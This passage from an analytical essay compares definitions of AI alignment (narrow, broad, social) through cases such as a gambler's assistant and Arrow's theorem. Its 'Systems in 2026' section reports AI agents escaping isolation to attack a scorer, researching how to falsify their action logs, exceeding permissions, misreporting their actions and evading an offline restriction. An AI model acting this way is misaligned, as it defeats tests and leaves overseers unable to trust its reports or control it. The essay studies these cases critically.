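Christiano argues for singling out this problem in four steps. If we built powerful AI with our current understanding, there is a good chance that it would not be trying to do what we wanted. If it were competent enough, its intentions would probably shape the future. We may well not understand much more by the time we can build such a system, and there is a significant risk that someone will build it anyway. This argument is only about motive, so it gives no reason to worry about bad institutions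 or values that drift over time. Christiano accepts that these may matter too, but he thinks they need a separate argument, and that calling everything "alignment" doesn't supply one. He objects that if the word covers whatever makes advanced AI turn out well, it also covers high-energy physics research that would stop an AI system from accidentally causing a physical catastrophe.

Dai worried that the definition would decide research priorities without open debate. Christiano had originally called many of the problems it leaves out "much less urgent". He later said he shouldn't have written this, because it is bad to use a definition to rank research. He also said he didn't think it was obvious that alignment should come first. He kept the definition so that people could discuss the problems separately and compare them.

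Shah explained the definition's appeal by comparing two approaches. The older one is to define the behaviour we want, typically as a function that scores outcomes, and then build a system that optimises it. Christiano's is to build a system with the right motivation and then make it competent. Shah noted that we can easily imagine a human who sincerely tries to help, but not one who could write down the best behaviour for someone else's goals. He also expected errors to do less harm under Christiano's approach. A powerful optimiser with a slightly wrong definition of the goal can produce terrible results because it will pursue whatever the definition got wrong, while a slightly incompetent helper mostly causes small problems, with exceptions such as the unaligned successor.

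Dai pointed out an advantage of the older division: if someone wrote down the right goal, engineers could reuse it in each better optimiser. A perfect imitation of a helpful human would solve the motivation problem, but nobody knows how to extend that solution to a system much more competent than a human. Shah accepted that this was a drawback. It weakens the hope of solving motivation first and leaving competence for later, because a solution that works at one level of ability may not carry over to the next.

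### Whether an aligned system would help with the rest

The most ambitious defence of narrow alignment is that it would be enough to start with, because a well-motivated system could help to solve everything the definition leaves out. Shah's version of the argument has roughly these steps:

1. We can build a capable AI system that is trying to do what its operator wants.
2. The operator wants help in understanding their own values, and wants to protect those values in the meantime.
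3. Until the operator understands them well enough, the system avoids actions that are both high-impact and irreversible.
4. The system is good at giving this kind of help.
5. The operator has time to use the help before events or competitors force a decision.
6. So the operator will probably solve the remaining problems.

The operators of CritIs would not ask for help examining their values, so premise 2 already excludes some of the people we most worry about. Shah was very pessimistic that a system would help with deep questions about values if its operators saw no need for that help, but much more hopeful if they did. People who no longer had to worry about food, shelter or disease could deliberate for a long time, and a deferential system could bring them arguments they had missed.

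Dai asked how the system in premise 3 could know which actions are high-impact before it knows what its operator values. Someone who believes that only preventing suffering matters might conclude that they should spend everything they have on stopping humanity from settling space, because more people could mean more suffering. For them, any money or time that went to something else would be an irreversible loss. A system could avoid every action that would be irreversible under any values its operator might have, but if it were very uncertain about those values, it could do almost nothing. Alex Turner, who was working on measures of impact, replied that a system can be usefully cautious without knowing the operator's values. Its developers could penalise it for changing how well it would be able to achieve various goals, even randomly chosen ones, and he reported early experiments in which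 this worked. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that a system will do serious damage, but it doesn't help an operator who thinks that waiting is itself disastrous.

The main disagreement is about premise 4. Dai agreed that a well-motivated system would easily realise that it should help people to understand their values, but thought that "actually helping seems much harder". If the system showed someone a powerful moral argument, it would have to be able to tell them whether the argument was good or merely persuasive. It would also have to consult people without corrupting their judgement, which Dai feared even a helpful system might do if its questions took them far outside familiar situations. Shah suggested gradually expanding what AI systems do, with people refusing anything that looks important until they have thought about it at length. Dai thought the system would still have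 to break large questions into small ones that people can safely answer, and that a system could be bad at this while being excellent at engineering.

I think Dai has the stronger argument. Developers can train a system on programming or mathematics by checking its answers, but nobody has a set of correct answers about what a person should value. We should therefore expect systems to become good at technical work before they become good at questions about values. A system that sincerely tries to help could then speed up the technologies that make those questions pressing, while being of little use in answering them. Shah was less optimistic about defending people's values against manipulation than about understanding those values, because defence takes great skill and manipulators won't wait for systems to acquire it, though he thought this problem was further off.

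Shah relied partly on people agreeing to hold back dangerous uses of AI, which bears on premise 5. Dai asked why the same cooperation couldn't delay AI itself until someone had solved the problem of motive, in which case alignment wouldn't be urgent either. Shah replied that it is easier to make rules about something before it starts, and that people will more readily put off one benefit, such as a trip to Mars, if another, such as a hovercar, is on its way. This reasoning may hold for settling space, but it is less reassuring about persuasion by AI systems, which is already happening.

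For a conscientious operator who is in no hurry, the argument is a good reason to work on the system's motives first. But narrow alignment still doesn't guarantee outcomes people would endorse, because premises 2 and 5 are about what people want and how they treat each other, and the system's motives can't make those premises true.

### Carlsmith's alternative

In notes from August 2024, Carlsmith defines solving the alignment problem without specifying what motives the resulting systems must have. The definition requires people to have avoided a bad AI takeover, built superintelligent agents of the dangerous kind, gained access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and become able to get a good part of those benefits from the agents themselves.

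In a later essay, Carlsmith replaces "takeover" with "loss of control". An AI system has "gone rogue" if it seeks power in certain ways, for instance by resisting shutdown or lying about its abilities, and neither its user nor its designer intended this. Control is lost when rogue systems become the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined or dead. If nobody thought about a situation in advance, Carlsmith would usually ask whether the users or designers would have strongly rejected the behaviour after a bit of reflection, which is close to Christiano's mild idealisation.

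The two accounts treat containment differently. Developers could solve the problem in Carlsmith's sense even with a hostile superintelligence, if tight restrictions prevented it from doing damage and it still did excellent work. Christiano's definition of alignment excludes methods such as locking an AI system in a secure box, because they manage a difference in aims without removing it.

Carlsmith's definition also refers to outcomes, so we can ask directly which ones it excludes.

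| Outcome | Compatible with having solved the problem? |
|---|---|
| Rogue AI systems take control before anyone has safe access to superintelligence | No |
| Superintelligent agents exist, but people can safely use them only for a few tasks | No |
| Rogue systems take control later, after a less careful developer builds them | Yes |
| A totalitarian regime has safe superintelligence and uses it mainly for bad ends | Yes |
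| A cult builds an AI system to destroy the world, and it tries to | Yes, since the system is not rogue |
| People freely hand power to AI systems, with bad results | Yes |
| Superintelligence could cure cancer, but nobody uses it for this | Yes |

The definition therefore excludes only one kind of catastrophe, and only until someone solves the problem. It also requires only "access" to benefits, which people have if they could obtain the benefits by directing their systems to provide them, whether or not they ever do. Carlsmith says that solving the problem in this sense is very far from enough on its own. The definition also leaves out some outcomes that many people might welcome. If humanity never builds superintelligent agents, it has "avoided" the problem and not solved it, and Carlsmith thinks that giving up some of the benefits for safety should remain an option.

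Carlsmith most wants superintelligence to help with the transition to a world of advanced AI. This includes making the next generation of systems safe, improving cooperation between governments and companies, and thinking through hard ethical questions. Carlsmith makes Shah's argument with a more modest conclusion, that some people will be able to ask for this help. They may not ask, though, and they may not have enough time. Carlsmith accepts that when one developer solves the problem, a rogue system may already be loose, or less cautious developers may hold too much of the power.

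### Systems in 2026

So far we have assumed that someone can build a system that meets the narrow definition, but leading developers could not do this reliably in 2026. The most detailed evidence is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examines the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. OpenAI was testing the agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which were impossible because of an oversight. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass without doing the task.

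Judged against the four cases above, this doesn't look like an honest mistake. METR reports that agents joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks. They also did extensive research on how to falsify the records of their own actions, which someone who had made an honest mistake would be unlikely to do. Roughly 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained some falsification, all of it on a small scale. The investigators drew on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, which is better evidence of motive than behaviour alone, but they left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

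The evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to interpret. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved the release in September. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model tended to go beyond its permissions without checking back, and in some tests it didn't accurately disclose its actions. Going beyond its permissions could be a misjudgement about when to check back, which Christiano's definition allows. The inaccurate reports are more worrying, but they could also result from incompetence, and the published accounts aren't detailed enough to rule this out.

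Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* also describes an incident during the training of a different OpenAI model. On 20 September, the model, which was supposed to work offline, got around a restriction and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged this after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later.

Mint also reports that Astra was less prone to "laziness", the tendency to ease off when a task gets hard, and that OpenAI faced a choice between making a model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions. If that is right, it complicates the plan to get the motive right first and add competence later. Persistence is part of an assistant's competence, and here more of it seems to have come with weaker adherence to what the operator had authorised.

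## Broad alignment: a system that does what is good or what humans value

The terrorists who control CritIs and the novelist who ruins her heart both have systems that try to do what they want. A broad definition of alignment instead aims the system at something better than its operator's wishes, such as people's real interests, a society's values or what is morally right. This prevents some of the failures of narrow alignment but allows new ones, because people can reject what is good for them, and even what is right.

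### Six targets and one request

Gabriel sets out six alignment targets in order, moving from each to the next because the next might fix a fault in it. The definitions apply to a single person and a single system.

| Target | The system does | What the system has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What I tell it to do | The literal meaning of my words |
| Expressed intentions | What I mean it to do | The language, culture and institutions that give my words their implied meaning |
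| Revealed preferences | What my behaviour shows that I prefer | My past choices, and how rational they were |
| Informed preferences | What I would want if I were rational and informed | The facts I lack, and how I would respond to them |
| Interests | What is objectively best for me | What makes a human life go well |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines this | Which moral beliefs count, and whose |

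Suppose a gambler has £6,000 in a savings account and £40,000 in a pension, and tells his AI assistant to move his savings to his betting account. A system that follows instructions literally might cash in the pension too, at a heavy tax penalty, because a pension is a kind of saving. Something similar happened in CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game, when an AI system trained to maximise its score went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A system that follows the gambler's intentions would work out that he means the £6,000 and move only that.

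He then loses the £6,000 in a weekend. The system interpreted his intention correctly, but the intention was a bad one. Gabriel adds that a very fast system can't wait for a person to form an intention about every choice, so it needs something else to guide it.

The system could instead infer what the gambler wants from his behaviour. He has moved money to the betting site on each of his last 20 paydays, so a system that follows revealed preferences might start moving it before he asks. This would solve the problem of speed but make the gambling worse. The inference is also unreliable. He may value betting at 10 and saving at 5 and act accordingly, or he may value betting at 5 and saving at 10 but give in to a craving every payday. Both explanations predict the same transfers, so observing 20 more would not help to choose between them. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell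 called this problem *degeneracy*, meaning that many different sets of goals make the same behaviour optimal. The system therefore has to assume something about how rational the person is. Everyday choices also reveal little about what someone would want in an emergency.

Following a person's informed preferences corrects for their mistakes. Suppose the gambler thinks that roulette is due to land on red because it has landed on black six times in a row. On a wheel with 37 pockets, 18 of them red, a £100 bet on red returns £97.30 on average, whatever happened before. If he would drop his plan on learning this, the system leaves his savings alone. But if he knows the odds and wants the excitement anyway, his informed preference is still to gamble. Gabriel cites Hume's view that someone can be fully informed, reason perfectly about means and still have any goal at all, including one that harms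 them. Kant, Parfit and others have argued that reason also rules out worthless goals, such as devoting one's life to counting blades of grass. But they disagree about which goals those are, so a designer would have to choose between their views.

A system that serves the gambler's interests would decline the request, or suggest that he block himself from the site. These interests include health, security, education, relationships and autonomy, and Gabriel thinks people disagree about them less than about what reason requires. But suppose the gambler owes his sister £2,000 and she has no proof of the loan. Keeping the money may be in his interest, but it would still be wrong for the system to help him do so. The concept of interests also doesn't settle how to weigh one person's interests against another's, or whether future people and animals count.

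The last target, values, can combine the others. Under John Stuart Mill's harm principle, people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else. A system that followed it might repay the sister and then move the remaining £4,000, since the gambler would be risking only his own money. A system aligned with the values of a society that condemns gambling might refuse. One that gave priority to the worst-off might have to give the money to someone poorer. Gabriel considers it a major difficulty to choose the values and another to decide who chooses them. He looks for a fair process to settle both, which is a question of legitimacy.

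As we go down the list, the system becomes less likely to help the gambler ruin himself and more likely to do something he rejects. A system that serves his interests may be right to refuse him, but he will not approve of the refusal that evening and may never do so.

The best target may also depend on what a system can affect. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, suggest that it may be fine to align a personal assistant with your preferences if you are the only person it can significantly affect. They don't think one person's preferences should direct a system that can shape the whole future of humanity.

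### Minimalist and maximalist alignment

Gabriel also distinguishes minimalist from maximalist alignment. *Minimalist* alignment ties an AI system to some plausible scheme of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes. *Maximalist* alignment ties it to the correct or best scheme, for a whole society or the world. In the gambler's case, a minimalist would be satisfied if the system didn't raid his pension or help him steal. A maximalist would also want it to make the right decision about the remaining £4,000.

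Minimalism is easier to agree on, because people with very different values mostly want to avoid the same disasters. It is also less ambitious than maximalism, and Gabriel thinks we may eventually have to go further. Maximalism is riskier because if a designer is wrong about the best scheme of values and builds a powerful system to pursue it everywhere, there is no other scheme to limit the damage.

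Gabriel doubts what he calls the *simple thesis*, that engineers can first work out how to align a system with any values and load the right ones later. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise its total reward over time, much as a utilitarian tries to maximise total happiness. Rights are harder to express in this form, because philosophers such as Robert Nozick treat a right as a limit on what anyone may do in pursuit of a total. A developer might try to prohibit rights violations by subtracting 1,000 points for each one, but the system will then violate a right whenever it expects to gain more than 1,000 points by doing so.

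Gabriel was writing in 2020, and developers now also use written principles to generate training feedback, so they can at least state a right in words. But Großmann points out that the model still has to generalise from a finite set of principles or examples to situations that never came up in training.

Even if a system learns values from people, somebody still has to choose which values it should follow. They must decide who counts as a moral expert if the system imitates one, or whether to include sociopaths if it learns from everyone's behaviour. Gabriel argues that because people can be mistaken, facts about what they do or believe can't establish what a system ought to do.

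### The case against preferences

Much technical work nevertheless takes human preferences as its target, partly for convenience. Dale and Saad note that social scientists have established ways to measure preferences and machine-learning researchers have techniques for extracting them from data, but they add that being tractable does not make an approach correct.

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues challenge this practice in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025), which Großmann cites for the claim that preferences are only a limited representation of human values. One of their objections is that a preference leaves out the content of the value behind it. Suppose two people both prefer keeping their savings to betting them, one because she is cautious and the other because his religion forbids gambling. When a friend offers each of them a free lottery ticket, she takes it and he refuses. A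 system could predict this if it had learned their reasons, but not if it had learned only that both prefer saving to betting.

They also object that the usual mathematical representation, a utility function, gives every option a number on a single scale, although some values may not be comparable in this way. For example, a woman might be unable to decide between a job abroad and staying to care for her father. If the two options were exactly equal for her, an extra £100 of salary would make her choose the job. But she is still undecided when offered the extra money, which suggests that she has no common scale for the two options. A system that assigns them numbers anyway will treat one as better, or both as equal, when she believes neither.

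Their last objection concerns expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice. Under this theory, a rational agent picks the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. The theory doesn't distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones, so even a sadist can satisfy it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to align AI systems with normative standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. They want all the relevant stakeholders to negotiate and agree on these standards. For a financial assistant, the standards might require it to explain the odds to the gambler, wait a day and then do as he asks, which is roughly what we would expect of a conscientious human adviser.

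Role-based standards have a practical advantage over aligning a system with the gambler's interests. An auditor doesn't need a theory of what makes life go well to check whether the assistant explained the odds and waited. But the gambler might agree that the rules for financial assistants are reasonable and still wish, a week later, that somebody had stopped him. So role-based standards could at best guarantee that people endorse how a system treats them, rather than the outcome, and even that depends on the stakeholders reaching an agreement.

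### Systems that are morally right

The most ambitious target for alignment is moral truth. Baum imagines that philosophers discover a moral theory, T, that convinces everyone and is confirmed to be correct. Engineers find T easy to encode, and soon every AI agent acts on it. The Jones family sends its robot to do the weekly shopping, but it never comes back, and neither do other people's robots. According to T, an agent without moral standing of its own must always put people in the greatest need before errands for the relatively privileged, so the robots are building wells, handing out medical supplies and weaving mosquito nets instead.

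The Joneses accept T, so if endorsing an outcome means judging it to be right, they endorse the empty fridge. But many people believe they ought to give more to charity and would still object if their bank did it for them. Baum concludes that even if people agreed about morality, they would still judge a machine by other standards, such as whether it obeys the law, respects social conventions and does what its owner intends. He calls this variety of standards *normative pluralism*, to distinguish it from disagreement about moral values, which is assumed not to exist in the story.

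Baum has some sympathy with the reply that a correct moral theory would leave room for the shopping. He doubts that morality requires people to be saints, and thinks it may be permissible to build a robot that gives its owner's goals some weight. But this is a reason to doubt that T is true, and nobody can guarantee in advance that the true theory will be less demanding.

Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, raises a far worse possibility than the Joneses losing some groceries so that somebody else gets a well. The right thing for a superintelligence to do, he suggests, might be to let humanity gradually go extinct and fill the universe with a society of a particular kind of lizard. He asks whether we would accept this and, if not, whether we can be sure that morality doesn't require it. If morality does require it, a system that replaces us with the lizards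 is perfectly aligned on a maximalist definition that takes moral truth as its target.

Conitzer puts this in a footnote and doesn't suggest that it is likely. If a philosopher presented the argument, most of us would treat its conclusion as proof of a mistake in the reasoning, and we would probably be right. It is harder to be confident if the reasoning comes from a system that is usually right where we are wrong. Shock is also a poor test of moral error, since many slave owners would have been shocked by the idea that slavery was a crime.

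### Whether being right brings approval

Moral realists believe that there are facts about right and wrong. Dale and Saad distinguish more exactly between *stance-independent* moral facts, which hold whatever anyone's moral attitudes are, and *stance-dependent* ones, which depend on those attitudes, as the rules of etiquette do.

If moral facts are stance-independent, a system can do what is right without anyone approving. To conclude that people will approve, we must also assume that they recognise the moral facts and care about them enough to make the sacrifices they require. The flaming letters ensure that people recognise the moral facts, but the Joneses may still want their shopping. In the lizard case, both assumptions could fail.

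Evolution gives a reason to expect that people would fail to recognise what is good. Dale and Saad discuss *evolutionary debunking arguments*, and introduce them with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. In it, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have good reason to hold it. Debunkers argue that natural selection did something similar to our values, because it favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, and knowing moral truths would not have helped. If they are right, our values would match the moral truth only by coincidence, and a system that acted on that truth might well do things we would hate.

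These arguments are very controversial, and Dale and Saad don't claim that they succeed. But a strong version would undermine any attempt to align a system with moral truth. Dale and Saad argue that it would cast doubt even on telling the system to follow whatever moral theory is true, without saying which, because the decision to use this criterion is itself a normative judgement.

Stance-dependent views tie morality more closely to what people approve of. Constructivism, one such view, holds that the moral facts are whatever people's existing attitudes would settle into after fully informed reflection. People who completed this reflection would approve of what is right, more or less by definition, but the people who live with the outcome have not completed it. Dale and Saad describe someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong, but who would lose that belief through such reflection.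 A system that acted on the moral facts might waste food in front of her, and she would object.

It may not be clear what people would approve of if they understood everything. Conitzer imagines humans who exist to serve ants and set up a council to determine what ants would want if they understood more. The council decides that ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light. But an ant that could understand relativity would be so different from real ants that there may be no fact about what the real ants would want. The same could be true of people and options that only a superintelligence can understand. This is a serious problem for any target that consists of idealised preferences, including *coherent extrapolated volition*, a proposal to act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer.

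Some anti-realists think there are no moral facts at all. If they are right, nobody can align a system with moral truth, and a developer who claims to have done so has instead aligned it with somebody's beliefs.

Conitzer points out that moral realists have some reason to feel comfortable leaving decisions to a superintelligence, because it is more likely than we are to work out the moral facts. But the system could be right and still reach conclusions that we dislike. The more we rely on it to find moral truths we have missed, the less reason we have to expect that we will like them.

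Gabriel thinks the debate about moral facts matters little here, because in practice developers can only align a system with beliefs about value. He also sees good reasons to use a community's shared moral beliefs even if no objective values exist, since they help people cooperate and live together. Using shared beliefs would rule out the lizards, because hardly anybody believes in them. But then we could not expect the system to be right where a community is wrong. A system aligned with the shared beliefs of slave owners, for example, would have helped to run the plantations. Dale and Saad warn that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one.

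### Aim, scope and constituency

"The system is aligned" is incomplete in the same way as "people endorse the outcome". Baum argues that we have to specify three things. The *aim* is the kind of standard, such as safety, legality, morality or the user's intentions. The *scope* is whether we are judging the outcome or the execution, meaning how the system brought it about. The *constituency* is the person, group or society at large whose standard it is.

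With these distinctions we can locate the failures so far.

| Case | The system satisfies | The system violates | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gambler loses his savings | His intentions | His interests | Aim |
| The robots leave to build wells | Morality, by everyone's standard | The Joneses' intentions | Aim and constituency |
| The lizards replace humanity | Moral truth | Humanity's preferences | Aim |
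| The patrols follow recorded crime | The police force's wishes | The residents' wishes | Constituency |
| Peter gets his restaurant table through a threat that would horrify him | Peter's wishes about the outcome | Peter's wishes about the execution | Scope |

Each kind of failure needs a different repair. Peter wanted something reasonable, and the fault lay in how his assistant got it, so a better aim would not have helped him. Serving the police force's long-term interests instead of its wishes would not satisfy the residents, because the standard would still be the force's own. Consulting everyone would not bring back the Joneses' shopping, since everyone already agrees about T.

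Baum then defines alignment as a matter of degree. Let Y be an aim, such as morality, and X a particular standard for it, such as utilitarianism. A system's *X,Y-alignment* increases with the proportion of its behaviour, across all relevant situations, that is consistent with X. The system is perfectly aligned if all of its behaviour is consistent with X, and sufficiently aligned if enough of it is, in a wide enough range of foreseeable situations.

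The definition is clear, but it ignores how much each action matters. Suppose one system tells a small lie in one action out of every thousand, and another behaves perfectly except for a massacre in one action out of a million. By proportion, the liar is 99.9% aligned and the killer is 99.9999% aligned. Baum lets the threshold for "sufficient" depend on context, so it can be stricter where the stakes are high, but no threshold would pass the liar and fail the killer. To infer from a high degree of alignment that people can accept the outcome, we would have to weight violations by the harm they do.

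Baum describes a system that satisfies every aim at once as aligned *all things considered*. He warns that such alignment may be logically impossible, because different standards can require incompatible actions. For example, the Joneses' only robot can't both bring home their groceries and spend the day digging a well.

### Defining alignment by good outcomes

The targets so far all describe what a system should match and leave the outcome open, but a definition can also include the outcome. Arbital's *AI alignment*, an entry in an online reference work, describes alignment as the study of how to develop sufficiently advanced AI systems "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". "Good" here is a placeholder for a complicated idea that people are still debating. Under this definition, the field includes everything relevant to whether advanced AI turns out well, including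 forecasts of how quickly a system might gain new abilities.

Arbital's *Total alignment* describes a perfect result, in which a system can assess the exact value of any well-described outcome. It defines value as whatever we "really do or really should value". What people do value and what they should value can differ greatly, so the second standard may require an outcome that the first rules out.

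Arbital defines a field of research, but we can adapt its definition to say that a system is aligned if running it produces good outcomes. If "good" includes being acceptable to the people affected, the guarantee is true by definition, as it was with Carlsmith's condition of no bad takeover. But nobody can find out before running a system whether it is aligned in this sense.

In Großmann's example of a system that invents the Transformer in 2000, engineers who wanted to know that year whether it was aligned would have had to predict chatbots, the companies that sell them and the effects of those companies' products. Inspecting the system more closely would not have helped. In another example, an AI system helps a pharmaceutical company improve a protein interaction for a new treatment. Later a pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction, so the same ability could now help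 someone cause harm. If the pathogen did not exist when the system did its work, the information needed to judge whether the system was aligned did not exist then either.

Even in hindsight, people may be unable to tell whether a system did what is good. In another of Conitzer's stories, humans get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten ant colonies, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them next to the colonies. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants before the humans kill it. The ants couldn't have predicted this, and because they have no concept of a farm, nobody can explain it to them afterwards. If a superintelligence is as far beyond humans as humans are beyond ants, people could live with a bad outcome and never learn what caused it.

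We could instead judge a system as negligence law judges people, by the outcomes that were reasonable to expect at the time. But if the evidence supports a 97% chance of a good outcome in each of a hundred independent cases, we should expect about three to turn out badly, even though every system was aligned by this definition. We can now assess alignment in advance, but it no longer guarantees a good outcome.

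The alternative is an independent target, such as the operator's interests. We can then ask whether a system is aligned before we know how things turn out, but the step from alignment to endorsement needs more premises:

1. The target includes everything that matters in the case.
2. The system knows enough about the world to achieve the target.
3. The people affected will accept what achieving it involves.

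If the assistant rightly keeps the gambler's savings out of his reach, premise 2 holds but premise 3 fails. In the version with the sister, a system that served only his interests would not satisfy premise 1. Premise 3 is the hardest to secure through better engineering because it concerns what people think rather than what the system does.

If a broad definition of alignment requires good outcomes, any system that satisfies it is guaranteed to produce them, but we can't use this guarantee because we can't tell in advance which systems satisfy the definition. If we instead define alignment by an independent target, we can at least try to tell, but then we have to argue separately that hitting the target will lead to an outcome people accept.

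Defenders of the outcome-based definition can answer that it keeps researchers focused on the actual goal, which is good outcomes. According to Arbital, there is no separate theory of "bridge safety" for building bridges that don't fall down, because not falling down is part of what it is to build a bridge. Likewise, we shouldn't treat building an advanced AI as one problem and getting it to produce good outcomes as a later, separate one. This argument has some merit, because a team that defines alignment as following intentions could meet its definition and announce that it had solved alignment even if the gambler lost all his money, while a team that defines alignment by outcomes would have to admit that it hadn't finished.

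Engineers calculate the loads on a bridge before it opens, and they can rely on the calculation because physics connects it to whether the bridge will stand. Alignment research can likewise have good outcomes as its goal and use an independent target as its test, but AI has no equivalent of physics to connect the two. That would take a theory of how a machine's behaviour affects a society, and of when people who want different things will accept the result.

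## When the people affected want different things

The police force is happy with its patrol software but many residents are not, so anyone who calls the software aligned has to say with whom. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct from social alignment. A system has *direct alignment* if its goals are consistent with those of its operator, whether or not it harms anyone else. It has *social alignment* if its goals are consistent with the broader goals of society, taking into account the welfare of everybody it affects. Christiano's definition concerns direct alignment. Other definitions refer to "our" values or objectives without making clear who "we" are.

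In one example, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network for as long as possible, and the system also makes politics more polarised. If the polarisation dismays Mark, he gave the system too narrow a goal, and direct alignment has failed. If he learns about it and keeps running the system anyway, the system is doing what he wants, and only social alignment has failed. The software and its effects could be identical in both cases, so we can't tell which kind of alignment has failed without knowing what Mark wants.

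### One person gains and fifteen lose

Economists call an effect on other people an *externality* if those people did not agree to it and nobody compensates them. Suppose a system perfectly aligned with its operator takes an action that benefits the operator by 10 and harms fifteen other people by 1 each. The net result is 10 − 15 = −5, and fifteen of the sixteen people affected would reject it. Aligning the system more closely with the operator would not help, because the operator wants the benefit.

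An operator who cares about other people may still go ahead. If the operator counts a loss to someone else as half as bad as the same loss to themselves, the action still looks worthwhile, with a net value of 10 − 7.5 = 2.5. The system would hold back only if the operator gave other people's losses more than two-thirds of the weight of their own.

One remedy Korinek and Balwit propose is a tax equal to the harm an action causes. Suppose an action gains the operator 10 but harms fifteen other people by 1 each. A tax of 15 would leave the operator 5 worse off, so a system that serves the operator would drop the action without any change in its goals. If the action harms only nine people, it produces a net gain of 1, but nine of the ten people affected would still reject it. After a tax of 9, the operator is still 1 ahead, and if the money goes to the nine, nobody loses. Korinek and Balwit therefore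 want operators to take externalities into account without necessarily eliminating them.

Setting the tax at the right level requires knowing how large the harm is, so they also suggest impact assessments like those governments require before building a motorway or a pipeline. Informal norms can help too, as when employees or customers put pressure on a company. They favour outright bans for the worst uses, and minimum standards or a right for injured people to sue for others. They would apply some rules to AI systems as well as to operators. Checking a lending algorithm for bias is easier than checking hundreds of loan officers, so a rule about the algorithm can catch an operator who ignores the law, or help one who means well but lacks experience.

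All this assumes that we know how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Economists do this with a *social welfare function*, which gives every outcome a score for society. A utilitarian function adds up everyone's welfare, while a maximin function counts only the worst-off person's welfare. If everyone in the nine-person case starts at 20, the action raises the total from 200 to 201 but lowers the worst-off from 20 to 19. Unless the person who loses is compensated, a system that follows the utilitarian function will act and one that follows the maximin function will not. The definition "aligned with society" is therefore incomplete until someone chooses a function.

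### Four parties

The word "operator" can also refer to both the company that builds an assistant and the person who uses it, and they may want different things. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) therefore describes alignment as a relationship between four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society. On this account, a system is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense in any of six ways, or if it harms the user or society without benefiting anyone.

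| Who benefits | Who loses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The system | The user | An assistant steers its user towards goals that it finds easier to achieve |
| The system | Society | An assistant pursues its own goal by getting users to spread false stories |
| The user | Society | A landlord uses an assistant to intimidate tenants |
| The developer | The user | An assistant keeps a lonely user talking because the company earns more that way |
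| The developer | Society | A company releases a risky system early to beat a rival |
| Society | The user | An assistant refuses to discuss foreign politics, on exaggerated grounds of national security |
| Nobody | The user | An assistant breaks down halfway through a tax return, and the user has to pay a fine |
| Nobody | Society | A screening system unfairly rejects applicants, and no one profits |

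Some losses don't count as misalignment. If strong privacy protection prevents a developer from collecting valuable data, the product may fail commercially, but Gabriel and colleagues would not call it misaligned for that reason. It also doesn't matter morally if users thwart the system's own goals, assuming the system has no moral standing.

The first six cases depend heavily on what counts as "disproportionately". Almost any useful assistant leaves somebody worse off in some way, and the list alone doesn't settle whether a gain of 10 for the user justifies a loss of 1 for each of nine others. Gabriel and colleagues would settle this with principles that people have chosen through a fair process. They think most researchers would agree that a value-aligned system must avoid all eight failures, but they leave open whether avoiding them is enough.

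They also treat society as one party, though they acknowledge that it isn't a monolith. In the patrol case, some residents may want more police on their street and others fewer. A system meant to serve "the residents" needs a way to turn their separate preferences into one decision.

### A majority against every option

There may be no option that most people want, so the obvious method of following the majority can fail. Suppose a town is considering three policies: patrols that follow the software, equal patrols in every district, or street lighting instead of patrols. Three residents rank them as follows.

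| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Software | Equal patrols | Lighting |
| Ben | Equal patrols | Lighting | Software |
| Cara | Lighting | Software | Equal patrols |

Ana and Cara prefer the software to equal patrols. Ana and Ben prefer equal patrols to lighting, and Ben and Cara prefer lighting to the software. So each policy loses to another by two votes to one. This is a *Condorcet cycle*, named after the French mathematician who described the problem in 1785. If the town votes in two rounds, with the winner of the first facing the remaining policy, the remaining policy always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result.

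The cycle means that, whatever the system does, two of the three residents would prefer the same alternative. But they may still accept what they get. If Ana, Ben and Cara all find equal patrols acceptable, the system can choose a policy that everyone endorses despite the cycle. If each of them accepts only their first choice, no voting rule can produce a policy that more than one of them supports.

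### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that majority voting is not the only method with this kind of trouble. He considered every method that takes people's rankings of the options and produces one collective ranking, and he set five conditions:

- **Any preferences allowed.** The method works whatever rankings people have.
- **Unanimity**, also called the Pareto condition. If everyone ranks X above Y, so does the collective ranking.
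- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The collective order of X and Y depends only on how people rank X against Y, and not on what they think of Z.
- **Consistency**, or transitivity. If the collective ranking puts X above Y and Y above Z, it also puts X above Z.
- **No dictator.** There is no single person whose preferences always prevail over everyone else's.

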